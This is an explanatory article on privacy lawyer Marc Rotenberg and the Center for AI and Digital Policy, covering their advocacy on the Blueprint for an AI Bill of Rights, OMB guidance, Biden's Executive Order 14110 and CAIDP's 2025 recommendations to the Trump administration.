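# Marc Rotenberg's positions on US AI policy, executive orders and Congress

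## Who is Marc Rotenberg, and what does he want from federal AI policy?

Marc Rotenberg (born 1960) is an American privacy lawyer. He founded and directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit in Washington, D.C. that presses governments to adopt rights-based rules for artificial intelligence. He and CAIDP want Congress to write such rules into law. They believe people should be able to learn how an automated system reached a decision about them, and to contest it. They also want federal agencies to follow the same rules when they buy or run AI, and they want American policy to match the international agreements the United States has endorsed. While Congress has not acted, CAIDP has asked the White House and the agencies to use their existing powers.

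Rotenberg came to AI through privacy law. After law school he worked as counsel to Senator Patrick Leahy on the Senate Judiciary Committee, and in 1994 he co-founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns and litigates on privacy and open government. He left EPIC in 2020 and founded CAIDP the same year. The two organisations are separate, and EPIC's statements since he left are not evidence of his views. His interest in automated decisions is older than CAIDP. CAIDP's list of his articles, *Commentaries*, includes "Bias by Computer" (2016) and "America Needs a Privacy Law" (2018), both in *The New York Times*. In 2019 he called in the same newspaper for democratic countries to agree on "red lines for certain A.I. applications".

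As of mid-2026, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) lists Rotenberg as executive director and a board member. Merve Hickok, who founded the website AIethicist.org, is president of the board and policy director, and is Rotenberg's most frequent co-author on AI. Christabel Randolph, the associate director, has written with him on prohibitions and on international frameworks. In letters from 2022 and 2023, Rotenberg signed as president and Hickok as chair or research director. The board also includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Anu Bradford. CAIDP names foundations and individuals among its donors and no AI company, though two donors are anonymous.

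Few of the documents are Rotenberg's alone. An article under his own name is the best evidence of his personal views. A CAIDP letter that he signed, usually with one or two colleagues, shows a position he was willing to defend as head of the organisation. Coalition letters, which CAIDP joins with other groups, are weaker evidence because their wording has to suit every signatory.

### The instruments of federal policy

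Much of the disagreement over what CAIDP has achieved depends on which kind of document is being discussed. The table lists these kinds roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| White paper | Nobody | The White House, by withdrawing or ignoring it |
| Company promise | The company, for as long as it chooses | The company |
| Executive order | Federal agencies | The president or any successor, by signing another order; Congress, by statute; a court, if the order is unlawful |
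| OMB memo (from the Office of Management and Budget) | Federal agencies and, through contracts, firms that sell to them | OMB, usually on the president's direction |
| Agency enforcement | The company in the case | The agency, or a court on appeal |
| Statute | Anyone whom Congress chooses to cover | Congress, by repeal; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional |

In October 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding white paper. Ten months later, two of its supporters, Shahi and Conner (2023), proposed that the White House make it binding in *Priorities for a National AI Strategy*, a paper for the Center for American Progress.

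Company promises reach further than a white paper because they cover the firms that build AI systems, but they depend on those firms to keep their word. AI developers made their first set of voluntary commitments to the White House starting in July 2023. The latest example is a September 29, 2026 accord between President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. It commits participating companies to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Trump compared the accord to a constitution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, which also described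 it as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that breaks a public promise may still face a deception claim from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency.

An executive order binds the agencies under the president. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the broadest on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. An OMB memo has less formal authority than an order, because OMB answers to the president, but it often matters more to an agency in practice because it turns a general direction into specific duties and deadlines. If a statute requires the memo, a new president can have OMB rewrite it, but OMB must still issue one until Congress repeals the requirement.

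Neither an executive order nor an act of Congress guarantees that an agency will do what it is told, and agencies that miss such deadlines seldom face consequences. In a letter of March 3, 2023 to the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel that advises the president, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (2023) complained that OMB had yet to begin work on rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 had told OMB to post a roadmap by June 2021, and the AI in Government Act of 2020 had also required it to act. Rotenberg, Hickok and Wonki Min, then a board member, signed the letter.

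Federal purchasing gives OMB some influence over private firms. Hickok and Hu (2024), in *Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights*, argue that purchasing rules could set expectations for data quality, model performance, risk assessment and documentation even without a broader AI law. Vendors would have to meet those expectations to win contracts, but the rules would not cover systems the government never buys.

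Agency enforcement applies an existing statute to a particular company. Anyone may complain to the FTC, but a complaint binds nobody and the agency may decline to act. CAIDP filed a complaint about OpenAI in 2023 and another about Zoom's use of machine learning on August 31 of that year.

Only a statute can place general duties on private companies and outlast a change of president, but a statute can also take protections away. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Overriding state law in this way is called preemption. CAIDP opposed preemption in a letter to the National Association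 of Attorneys General in May 2025, and in July 2026 it joined a court brief defending a California law on the transparency of training data. CAIDP is therefore calling for a federal statute that leaves state law in place.

### The standards CAIDP applies

Rotenberg helped write two important texts that CAIDP uses to judge governments. The first is The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which a civil-society coalition issued in Brussels on October 23, 2018. The OECD's profile page, *Marc Rotenberg*, credits him as a drafter. Three days after their publication, EPIC (2018), which he then led, presented the guidelines to the National Science Foundation in comments on a federal AI research plan.

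The guidelines have twelve clauses. Two give individuals rights: to know the basis of an AI decision about them, including its factors and logic, and to have a person make the final decision. Eight place obligations on institutions. An institution must identify itself as responsible for a system, avoid unfair bias, and evaluate the system's purpose, benefits and risks before deployment. It must ensure that decisions are accurate, reliable and valid, establish where the data came from, assess risks to public safety, and secure the system against attack. It must also terminate a system if humans can no longer control it. The other two clauses prohibit secret profiling by any institution and general-purpose scoring of citizens by national governments. In an explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice derives the ban on secret profiling from the duty of identification, because people cannot hold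 an institution to account if they do not know that it is profiling them.

More than 300 experts and 60 organisations endorsed the guidelines, according to CAIDP's campaign material, *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights* (2022). CAIDP offered them to OSTP as "a good model" and asked it to avoid qualifiers. But the right to a final human determination has no qualifier limiting it to serious decisions, so read literally it covers a declined card payment as well as a prison sentence. A legislature would have to decide which decisions are serious enough, with little guidance from the text.

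The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, issued its AI Principles in 2019. They cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, fairness, transparency, security and accountability. Rotenberg served on the expert group and helped draft them, according to the American Law Institute's *Marc Rotenberg*. The principles are not binding, but they are politically useful to CAIDP in Washington. The United States endorsed them during Trump's first term, so CAIDP can present its requests as fulfilling a Republican administration's commitment.

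CAIDP's own standard is its annual report, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, which has compared national policies since 2021. In the letter of March 2023, CAIDP repeated the report's eight recommendations. Countries should:

1. establish national AI policies that implement democratic values;
2. give the public a part in making AI policy, and set up strong independent oversight;
3. make sure that every AI system is fair, accountable and transparent;
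4. hold to the same principles when they develop, buy or use AI in public services;
5. stop using facial recognition to watch whole populations;
6. limit the deployment of lethal autonomous weapons;
7. implement the recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency;
8. establish a comprehensive, legally binding convention for AI.

CAIDP changed the list in the 2025 edition of *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, which makes seven recommendations. A binding convention existed by then, and CAIDP asked for global support for it. It also added calls for liability rules for AI systems, a UN special rapporteur, and human oversight throughout a system's life, including the termination duty from the 2018 guidelines. It dropped the general call for national policies and put more emphasis on implementation and enforcement.

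The report also ranks countries. In *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, a talk given in Toronto in May, Rotenberg (2026) presented the latest edition, which sorts 90 countries into five tiers using 12 metrics and moved the United States down to the third tier. He attributed the fall to the Trump administration's withdrawal from international commitments, its revocation of Biden's order and its retreat from global leadership. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, suggests that state lawmaking may have kept the country from ranking lower. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that federal policy turned toward deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills.

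The ranking is useful evidence of what governments have formally done, but poor evidence of how well AI systems treat people. Several metrics record whether a country has endorsed or implemented the OECD Principles, the UNESCO recommendation or the AI treaty, all of which CAIDP promotes. A government that doubts the value of those texts will score badly even if AI systems treat its citizens well.

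### The diagnosis of August 2022

Rotenberg and Hickok argued for a change in federal policy in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, a short article for the Council on Foreign Relations published on August 22, 2022. The article appeared under their own names and is separate from the annual report with the same main title.

They start from the claim that the United States "still lacks a national strategy" on AI policy. That was fair if a strategy means "a legislative agenda or clear statement of principles", which is what they found missing. But they also credit the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations with a coherent policy inside the executive branch, and cite two of Trump's executive orders. Congress had also passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

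Next they point to rules being written elsewhere. The European Union was preparing its AI Act, the Council of Europe (a separate human rights organisation with a wider membership) was drafting a treaty, and China had adopted a data protection law and a regulation on recommendation algorithms. Rotenberg and Hickok predict that such rules will spread. Europe offers a precedent, since the EU's data protection law had already shaped the conduct of technology firms elsewhere, which Bradford had named the "Brussels Effect". Their "Beijing Effect", in which Chinese rules would influence countries in Africa and Asia, is a conjecture, and they present it only as a possibility.

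The evidence that Washington was losing influence is more mixed. The United States had led the work on the OECD Principles but was "out of the loop" when UNESCO adopted its recommendation in 2021. It was not a UNESCO member at the time, which explains its absence at least as well as the lack of an AI strategy does. Talks with the EU in the Trade and Technology Council had lost momentum, which the article itself attributes to the war in Ukraine. The EU's high court had also twice found American privacy protection inadequate for transfers of personal data from Europe. That is good evidence of a gap in American privacy law, but it bears only indirectly on AI.

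Rotenberg and Hickok conclude from these cases that neither allies nor adversaries could tell what American AI policy was for. This is their own judgement, and they cite no foreign official who was confused. They argue that OSTP should finish the AI Bill of Rights, which they called "possibly the most significant AI policy initiative in the United States" after reviewing policies in 50 countries. They expected it to build trust and restore American leadership, but did not explain how a statement of principles would do this when the earlier orders and the OECD Principles had not.

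Later events support part of the argument. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and the Council of Europe opened its treaty for signature in September 2024. The United States signed the treaty that year without a general AI statute, so a country could evidently take part in international rule-making before it had legislated. By May 2026, Rotenberg was listing withdrawal from engagement with the treaty as one of the Trump administration's changes. This reversal is a stronger argument for legislation than any in the 2022 article, because it shows that a new president can drop most of a predecessor's AI policy.

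### Federal events, 2022 to 2026

- October 4, 2022: OSTP publishes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
- March 8, 2023: Hickok testifies at a House hearing on advances in AI.
- May 16, 2023: A Senate Judiciary subcommittee holds a hearing on the oversight of AI.
- July 2023: AI companies make their first voluntary commitments to the White House.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
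- March 28, 2024: OMB issues its memo on federal agencies' use of AI.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- February 2025: OSTP seeks public comments on Trump's AI Action Plan.
- May to July 2025: The House passes a ten-year bar on state AI laws, and the Senate removes it.
- June 2026: Two House members release a draft AI bill with a three-year bar on some state laws.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and the heads of six technology companies sign the accord on AI safety.

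## Why did he back an AI Bill of Rights that bound nobody?

Rotenberg backed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights because he expected it to lead to legislation. He compared the Blueprint to a 1973 government report on computer records, which was also nonbinding but led Congress to pass a privacy statute the following year. Five months after OSTP released the Blueprint, CAIDP asked for a statute to implement it, but Congress has not passed one.

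### The campaign, October 2021 to October 2022

The idea came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), whose director, Eric Lander, and deputy director, Alondra Nelson, proposed a bill of rights for AI in *Wired* on October 8, 2021. In *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, Lander and Nelson (2021) suggested four rights and called listing them "just a first step". They wrote that the government could protect those rights by refusing to buy products that violated them, requiring its contractors to respect them, or adopting new laws and regulations.

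Rotenberg responded within a month in *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights* (Kisselburgh and Rotenberg, 2021), written with Lorraine Kisselburgh, a social scientist who had worked with him on the Universal Guidelines. They advised OSTP to choose a few clear principles, build on earlier frameworks, work with both parties and move quickly. They thought the many existing statements of AI ethics had done little to restrain companies or governments. They wrote that ethics might be a starting point for AI policy, but "it is not the endpoint", so Rotenberg wanted more than a declaration from the outset.

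In April 2022 Nelson, by then in charge of OSTP, said the document would appear in May. On May 18 the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote to her asking that the AI Bill of Rights set out concrete principles, avoid qualifiers, build on earlier AI initiatives and be bipartisan. Rotenberg and Hickok signed the letter with dozens of other individuals, including the computer scientists Moshe Vardi and Eugene Spafford. Fifteen organisations endorsed it, most of them civil liberties and public-interest groups.

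OSTP published nothing in May. Before the Senate hearing for Arati Prabhakar, the nominee for OSTP director, CAIDP asked the committee to make sure she would commit to finishing the project. Rotenberg and Hickok pressed the same point in their August article for the Council on Foreign Relations. After the Senate confirmed Prabhakar, they drafted an open letter complaining that there had been "no word from OSTP about next steps". They argued that the delay hurt people whose housing, jobs, credit and education depended on opaque decisions.

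They were still gathering signatures for the open letter when OSTP released the Blueprint on October 4, so the letter cannot have prompted the release. CAIDP welcomed the Blueprint the same day. It is hard to tell whether CAIDP's earlier letters had any effect. OSTP listed the organisations that answered its request for information on biometrics and those that met its officials. CAIDP is on neither list, although Hickok's AIethicist.org answered the request.

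### From four rights to five principles

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)'s *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) applies to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. These systems include simple software as well as machine learning. The table compares the Blueprint's five principles with the four rights of 2021 and the two prohibitions in the Universal Guidelines, which CAIDP had offered OSTP as a model.

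| Subject | OSTP's proposal, 2021 | Blueprint, 2022 | Universal Guidelines' prohibitions, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A right to know when and how AI influences a decision that affects civil rights or liberties | Notice and explanation: people should know that a system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome | No secret profiling by any institution |
| Testing and bias | Freedom from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy, bias and representative data | Two principles: safe and effective systems, and protection from algorithmic discrimination | None |
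| Surveillance and data | Freedom from pervasive or discriminatory monitoring at home, at work and in the community | Data privacy: limits on collection, meaningful consent and closer oversight of surveillance | No secret profiling by any institution |
| Recourse | Meaningful recourse if an algorithm causes harm | Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out "where appropriate" and reach a person who can fix problems | None |
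| Scoring of citizens | None | None | No general-purpose score by a national government |

OSTP expanded most of its original list in the Blueprint. It gave discrimination its own principle and turned the freedom from surveillance into a broader set of rules on personal data. But it narrowed "meaningful recourse," which could have included compensation or a court hearing, to review by a human.

The Blueprint did not fully preserve the prohibition on secret profiling or the one on a single government score. Secret profiling would violate its notice principle, but OSTP accepted that there may have to be exceptions where notice would expose police sources and methods. The Universal Guidelines make no such exception. The Public Voice had explained in its memorandum that data protection law disfavours universal identifiers, and that a single government score carries a similar risk. The Blueprint's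 data privacy principle limits collection to what a specific context strictly requires, which would make such a score hard to defend, but none of the five principles forbids one.

### How the Blueprint measured up to CAIDP's requests

OSTP largely delivered concrete principles. A technical companion explains why each principle matters, what people should expect of a system, and how organisations have put similar protections into practice. It cites a sepsis prediction model, used at hundreds of hospitals, that performed worse than its designer had claimed, and a camera system in delivery vans that cost drivers their bonuses when other cars cut them off. The expectations include testing before deployment, checks for unequal results between groups, independent evaluation and the option of withdrawing a system. A purchasing officer could turn much of this into contract terms.

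The Blueprint plainly failed to avoid qualifiers. All five principles attach the phrase "whenever possible" to public reporting or to a person's access to reports. In its legal disclaimer, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy called the Blueprint "non-binding" and said it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". Under the disclaimer, the Blueprint also creates no enforceable legal right and does not limit lawful government activity, including law enforcement, national security and intelligence.

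Some of the softer wording is defensible. OSTP based the right to opt out on reasonable expectations in a given context and on protection from especially harmful effects, which gives a legislature some of the guidance that the Universal Guidelines lack. The treatment of law enforcement is harder to defend, because OSTP listed predictive policing and facial recognition among the systems the Blueprint should cover, then disclaimed any restriction on the agencies that use them.

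OSTP cited the OECD AI Principles and Trump's Executive Order 13960 and said the Blueprint was "fully consistent" with both. Its discussion of earlier frameworks does not mention the Universal Guidelines.

The Blueprint drew on work by both parties but attracted little visible Republican support. Two weeks after the release, the White House's *What They Are Saying* (2022) collected praise from civil rights groups, researchers and two software trade associations. It quoted three members of Congress, all Democrats. The list does not prove that Republicans were opposed, but the White House had good reason to quote a Republican if it could. For Rotenberg, limited Republican support was a more serious weakness than the qualifiers, because Congress could have tightened the wording only if enough members of both parties had wanted a bill.

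### "Fair AI Practices"

Rotenberg gave his own reading of the Blueprint on October 12, 2022, in Communications of the ACM's *Fair AI Practices*, an article under his name alone. He took the title from the "Fair Information Practices", five rules that a federal advisory committee led by the computer scientist Willis Ware had proposed in the 1973 report *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*:

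1. No organisation should keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
2. People should be able to find out what a record contains about them and how it is used.
3. People should be able to stop an organisation from reusing their information for another purpose without consent.
4. People should be able to correct or amend their records.
5. Organisations should make sure that data are reliable for their intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

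Rotenberg set the two lists side by side without matching their items, but most of the matches are clear. The first two rules anticipate notice and explanation, the third anticipates data privacy, and the fifth has something in common with safe and effective systems. The right to correct a record loosely resembles the right to have a person reconsider a decision. Protection from algorithmic discrimination has no counterpart in the 1973 list. OSTP also wrote that its principles "find kinship" with the older ones.

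Rotenberg valued both lists because they allocate "rights and responsibilities". Each gives individuals rights and assigns matching duties to organisations. Under the notice principle, for example, a person should know that a system is in use, and those who design, develop or deploy it should describe it in plain language and name whoever is responsible. A legislature can turn that pairing into law by defining who owes the duty and what happens if they neglect it, which is much harder to do with a general commitment to "ethical AI".

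The article was also a reply to critics. On the day of the release, Common Dreams' *Biden Takes 'Important First Step' With AI Bill of Rights Blueprint* (2022) reported that some commentators had panned the voluntary plan as "toothless". Rotenberg considered many criticisms "far off the mark". He argued that the 1973 report had set out no new rights and had relied on others to act, yet it still led to the Privacy Act of 1974. He had similarly told *MIT Technology Review* that the Blueprint was "a very good starting point", in remarks that Mind Matters (2022) reproduced.

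The precedent shows that a nonbinding report can lead to a statute, but it is less encouraging than Rotenberg suggested. Congress passed the Privacy Act a few months after Watergate drove President Nixon from office, when distrust of government files was unusually high. The Act also deals mainly with records held by federal agencies, so a law with the same scope would have left out most private employers, lenders and AI developers. Rotenberg acknowledged that it was too soon to say whether the Blueprint would have a similar place in history.

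### The request for legislation

In a statement on March 3, 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked the National AI Advisory Committee to include "a strong recommendation for legislative implementation" of the Blueprint in its first report. Rotenberg co-signed the statement, which describes the Blueprint's five principles as "Fair AI Practice" and a possible basis for national strategy. His personal reading of the principles had thus become CAIDP's position. CAIDP also reminded the committee that Biden had called that January for bipartisan legislation on large technology companies' algorithms. It asked the committee to let the public comment on a draft, and repeated an earlier complaint that the committee had hired a private contractor to write its recommendations.

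NAIAC recommended 24 actions in its report dated May 2023, but none was for Congress to enact the Blueprint's five principles. The committee announced the report on June 22, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023). In the introduction, NAIAC (2023) listed essentially the same principles as its "core beliefs": safe and effective systems, defences against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice of automated decisions, and recourse such as human intervention.

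The committee preferred the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in January 2023. It proposed an executive order under which at least three agencies would test the framework and report within a year. It also suggested that OMB could guide agencies in ensuring that their contractors had adopted the framework or something similar. The Blueprint appears among the tools for a proposed Chief Responsible AI Officer.

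This was a substantial defeat for CAIDP. The NIST framework helps an organisation find and manage risks in its own systems, but it gives a person affected by a decision nothing to invoke. Four of the committee's 26 members objected on similar grounds. In *Member Perspective*, Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) called the report's reference to the Blueprint "insufficient" and wanted Congress to legislate, starting with data privacy. The committee later moved slightly towards their position. NIST's *NAIAC Document Archive* (2025) lists an October 2023 recommendation on applying the framework with "a Rights-Respecting Approach".

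### The objections of Castro and the Chamber of Commerce

Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, rejected the Blueprint as soon as it appeared. Castro (2022) argued in *White House AI Bill of Rights Is All Wrong* that laws against discrimination and unlawful surveillance already apply to decisions made with AI. He also thought that officials who described AI as dangerous and biased would discourage graduates from working on it and make competing with China harder.

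Castro was right that using an algorithm does not excuse an employer from civil rights law, and OSTP acknowledged that existing law required some of the protections. His argument is weaker on transparency. Rejected applicants who do not know that software screened their applications are unlikely to bring a discrimination claim. Lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, but no general federal law requires an explanation of automated decisions. The Fourth Amendment, which Castro also cited, restricts the government, not private companies.

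Rotenberg's reply that the Blueprint contained "no new rights" answers the complaint about extra rules, but it makes Castro's other question, what the document added, more pressing. The best answer is that it put scattered protections in one place and identified gaps for Congress to fill. Castro accepted at least one gap, since he urged the administration to seek a comprehensive data protection law. CAIDP also wanted privacy legislation, so the two sides disagreed mainly about whether AI needed its own rules.

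The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected first to how OSTP had written the Blueprint. In February 2023 it filed freedom of information requests with six agencies. In *U.S. Chamber Submits FOIA Requests to Force AI Bill of Rights Transparency* (2023), it complained of a lack of transparency, "adequate stakeholder involvement" and a deliberative process.

OSTP's own account undercuts much of this. It held six panel discussions, received 130 responses to its request on biometrics, and ran two listening sessions with more than 300 participants in total. The Chamber's technology centre answered the request, and the Chamber appears on the list of organisations that met OSTP officials. But the formal request was about biometrics, and OSTP lists no comment period on a draft of the Blueprint. CAIDP could hardly dismiss that point, since it had asked NAIAC for the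 same chance to comment on a draft.

That August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) protested that agencies were treating the Blueprint, a white paper, as policy in federal purchasing, and that calls to make it mandatory would hurt American companies. The disclaimer supports the legal part of this argument, because an agency could not demand compliance based on the Blueprint alone. But it could write similar terms into its contracts under its own purchasing powers, as Lander and Nelson had suggested in 2021. Legislation would largely answer the Chamber's procedural complaint, because Congress would have to debate the text and vote on it, but it would not satisfy businesses that opposed the duties themselves.

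### After January 2025

The Blueprint lost its official backing when Biden left office, and Trump did not need to sign anything to undo it. The text remains on the archived Biden White House website, under a notice that describes the material as "frozen in time".

In March 2026 the Trump White House released its own recommendations to Congress, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. In *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy*, Castro (2026) praised its aims of removing barriers to deployment and supporting adoption across the economy.

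## What did CAIDP ask of the White House under Biden and Trump?

While Biden was president, CAIDP asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue rules on federal agencies' use of AI that a statute and an earlier Trump order already required. After Trump returned to office, CAIDP asked his administration to keep much of Biden's AI policy, often using language from Trump's first term. The administration kept the rules for agencies in revised form, but replaced the purchasing memo that CAIDP wanted to preserve. By Rotenberg's account, it also stopped engaging with the AI treaty that CAIDP wanted it to ratify.

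### OMB's missed deadlines

Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on December 3, 2020. It set nine principles for agencies' use of AI outside defence and national security, and required agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems. It also gave OMB 180 days to post a roadmap for more detailed guidance. Later that month Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020, which gave OMB 270 days, until late September 2021, to send agencies a memo on buying and using AI. OMB had to publish a draft for comment first.

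The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) complained to OMB on October 19, 2021, less than a month after the deadline for the memo. It warned that delay "places at risk fundamental rights, public safety" and American commitments to trustworthy AI. CAIDP quoted that warning in its March 2023 letter to the National AI Advisory Committee. Rotenberg co-signed the letter, which called the work "very delayed". CAIDP wrote to OMB again on April 24, 2023, according to the list of statements on its website.

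CAIDP was right about the delay, but it overstated what the Act required of OMB. It described the missing document as a "rulemaking" that would establish "regulations", when the Act called for a memo to agencies. A regulation has the force of law, and people can often sue an agency that breaks one. But someone harmed by an agency's AI system generally cannot sue over a breach of the memo itself.

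### Executive Order 14110 and the OMB memo of 2024

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 placed duties on developers and agencies. Its requirements for developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to notify the government when they trained a model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, according to the White House summary reproduced in The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023). They also had to share the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not let officials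 block a model's release.

Biden's order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 150 days to issue guidance for agencies. OMB's *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (2023) appeared within days and cited both the order and the AI in Government Act. OMB invited public comments on the draft, so CAIDP had the document and the consultation it had been requesting for two years. The order's deadline explains the timing better than CAIDP's letters do.

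OMB issued the final memo on March 28, 2024, the last day allowed. It covered "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, and for both it required agencies to assess a system's impact, test it in realistic conditions, have it independently evaluated, and monitor it in use. For rights-impacting AI, agencies also had to look for discrimination and notify people harmed by a decision. Where practicable, they had to offer human review and a way to opt out. An agency that did not follow the minimum practices had to stop using the system, as ITIF's *Comments to OMB on Responsible AI Procurement* (2024) explain. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply, according to Mondaq's *OMB Issues Memo to Guide Agency Use of AI*, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive individual practices.

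The memo came close to meeting CAIDP's standards. OMB required agencies to stop using a system if they had neglected the required checks, which resembles the termination duty in the Universal Guidelines, although that duty applies when humans lose control of a system. But "where practicable" is the sort of qualifier CAIDP had asked the White House to leave out of the Blueprint.

It is unclear how CAIDP judged the order and the draft at the time. Its list of statements has no entry on either, but the list may be incomplete. The CAIDP website's menu includes a page titled "OMB (US 2023)", which could concern the April letter or the November draft. Without a dated comment on the draft, there is no basis for crediting CAIDP with any change in the final memo.

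CAIDP did take part in the next consultation, on federal purchasing, with comments dated April 29, 2024. The Center for Data Innovation, Castro's think tank and a part of ITIF, filed the same day and asked OMB to support voluntary standard contract terms, which it thought would speed up purchasing and let a wider range of vendors compete. In her article with Hu that year, Hickok had emphasized the need for purchasing rules to set conditions that vendors must meet. OMB issued a separate memo on buying AI that autumn, and CAIDP later asked the Trump administration to keep it.

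### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. This immediately ended the requirement that developers share safety test results, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). But agencies had already finished much of the order's other work. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* quotes software lobbyist Shaundra Watson as expecting the completed reports and recommendations to stay in place unless agencies replaced them. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to write voluntary guidelines after Biden's order, also survived for the time being.

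Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It directed his advisers to review all agency policies and actions under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025) and to write an AI Action Plan. It also gave OMB 60 days to revise both of its AI memos.

CAIDP's list has no statement on the revocation, although it includes submissions that winter to the governments of India and Lesotho and to the California Assembly. Rotenberg's first known direct criticism came sixteen months later, in a May 2026 talk in Toronto, when he gave the revocation as one reason the United States had fallen in CAIDP's ranking. The best evidence from the time is what CAIDP told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) about the Action Plan in February and March 2025. CAIDP did not present those comments as a response to the revocation, so reading them that way is an inference.

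On that reading, CAIDP wanted to save the results of Biden's order without defending the order itself. CAIDP's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a web page for people planning to comment, reproduces a summary in which OSTP blamed the revoked order for hampering private innovation. CAIDP did not dispute the summary, and the page otherwise mentions the order only in a reading list, between documents from both Trump terms. CAIDP welcomed OSTP's request for comments and did not ask for the order to be reinstated. That was realistic, since Trump was still describing Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in his December 2025 order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

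### Ten recommendations for the AI Action Plan

CAIDP posted ten recommendations before it filed its comment on March 15, 2025. The page carries no signatures, so it is evidence of CAIDP's position and only indirectly of Rotenberg's. In summary, CAIDP asked the administration to:

1. encourage AI systems that need less energy and less data;
2. keep American leadership in global AI policy and ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention;
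3. fully fund the AI Safety Institute and lead on international safety standards;
4. carry forward the OMB memo on buying AI;
5. define and assign human roles and responsibilities for AI;
6. keep dangerous AI systems out of use in both government and the private sector;
7. do the same for systems that violate privacy, civil liberties and civil rights;
8. make AI systems understandable to experts and users;
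9. make AI systems well documented and traceable;
10. promote transparency in content moderation and in AI systems that affect Americans' lives.

The requests on the convention, the institute and the purchasing memo were the most specific, and officials could check whether the government had met them. They were also the hardest to persuade the Trump administration to accept, because all three initiatives dated from Biden's presidency. The recommendations on dangerous and rights-violating systems were much broader and would apply to private companies. But CAIDP did not say who would decide that a system was dangerous or which law would keep it off the market. An action plan could not have imposed such a general ban without a statute.

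CAIDP's vocabulary had changed since March 2023, when it wrote to the advisory committee asking for measures against "algorithmic discrimination" and quoting Biden's instruction to agencies to protect the public from it. The 2025 list does not contain the words "discrimination" or "bias", or mention the Blueprint. Under the heading "Algorithmic Fairness", CAIDP asked for transparency, starting with content moderation, a subject on which Republicans had long accused technology companies of political bias. It presented privacy, civil liberties and civil rights as "American values". CAIDP did not explain the change, but it was probably choosing words that the new administration could accept.

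### Trump's own wording

In its reading list, CAIDP directed commentators to section 3 of Executive Order 13960, where Trump had set out principles for agencies. CAIDP took three of its ten recommendations almost word for word from that section.

| Subject | Executive Order 13960, section 3 (2020) | CAIDP's recommendation (2025) | What CAIDP left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human roles | Roles and responsibilities "clearly defined, understood, and appropriately assigned" | Roles and responsibilities "clearly defined, and appropriately assigned" | "Understood" |
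| Understandable AI | "sufficiently understandable by subject matter experts, users, and others, as appropriate" | "sufficiently understandable by subject matter experts and users" | "Others" and "as appropriate" |
| Traceable AI | Uses of AI, with relevant inputs and outputs, "well documented and traceable, as appropriate and to the extent practicable" | Systems "well documented", with traceable inputs and outputs | "As appropriate" and "to the extent practicable" |

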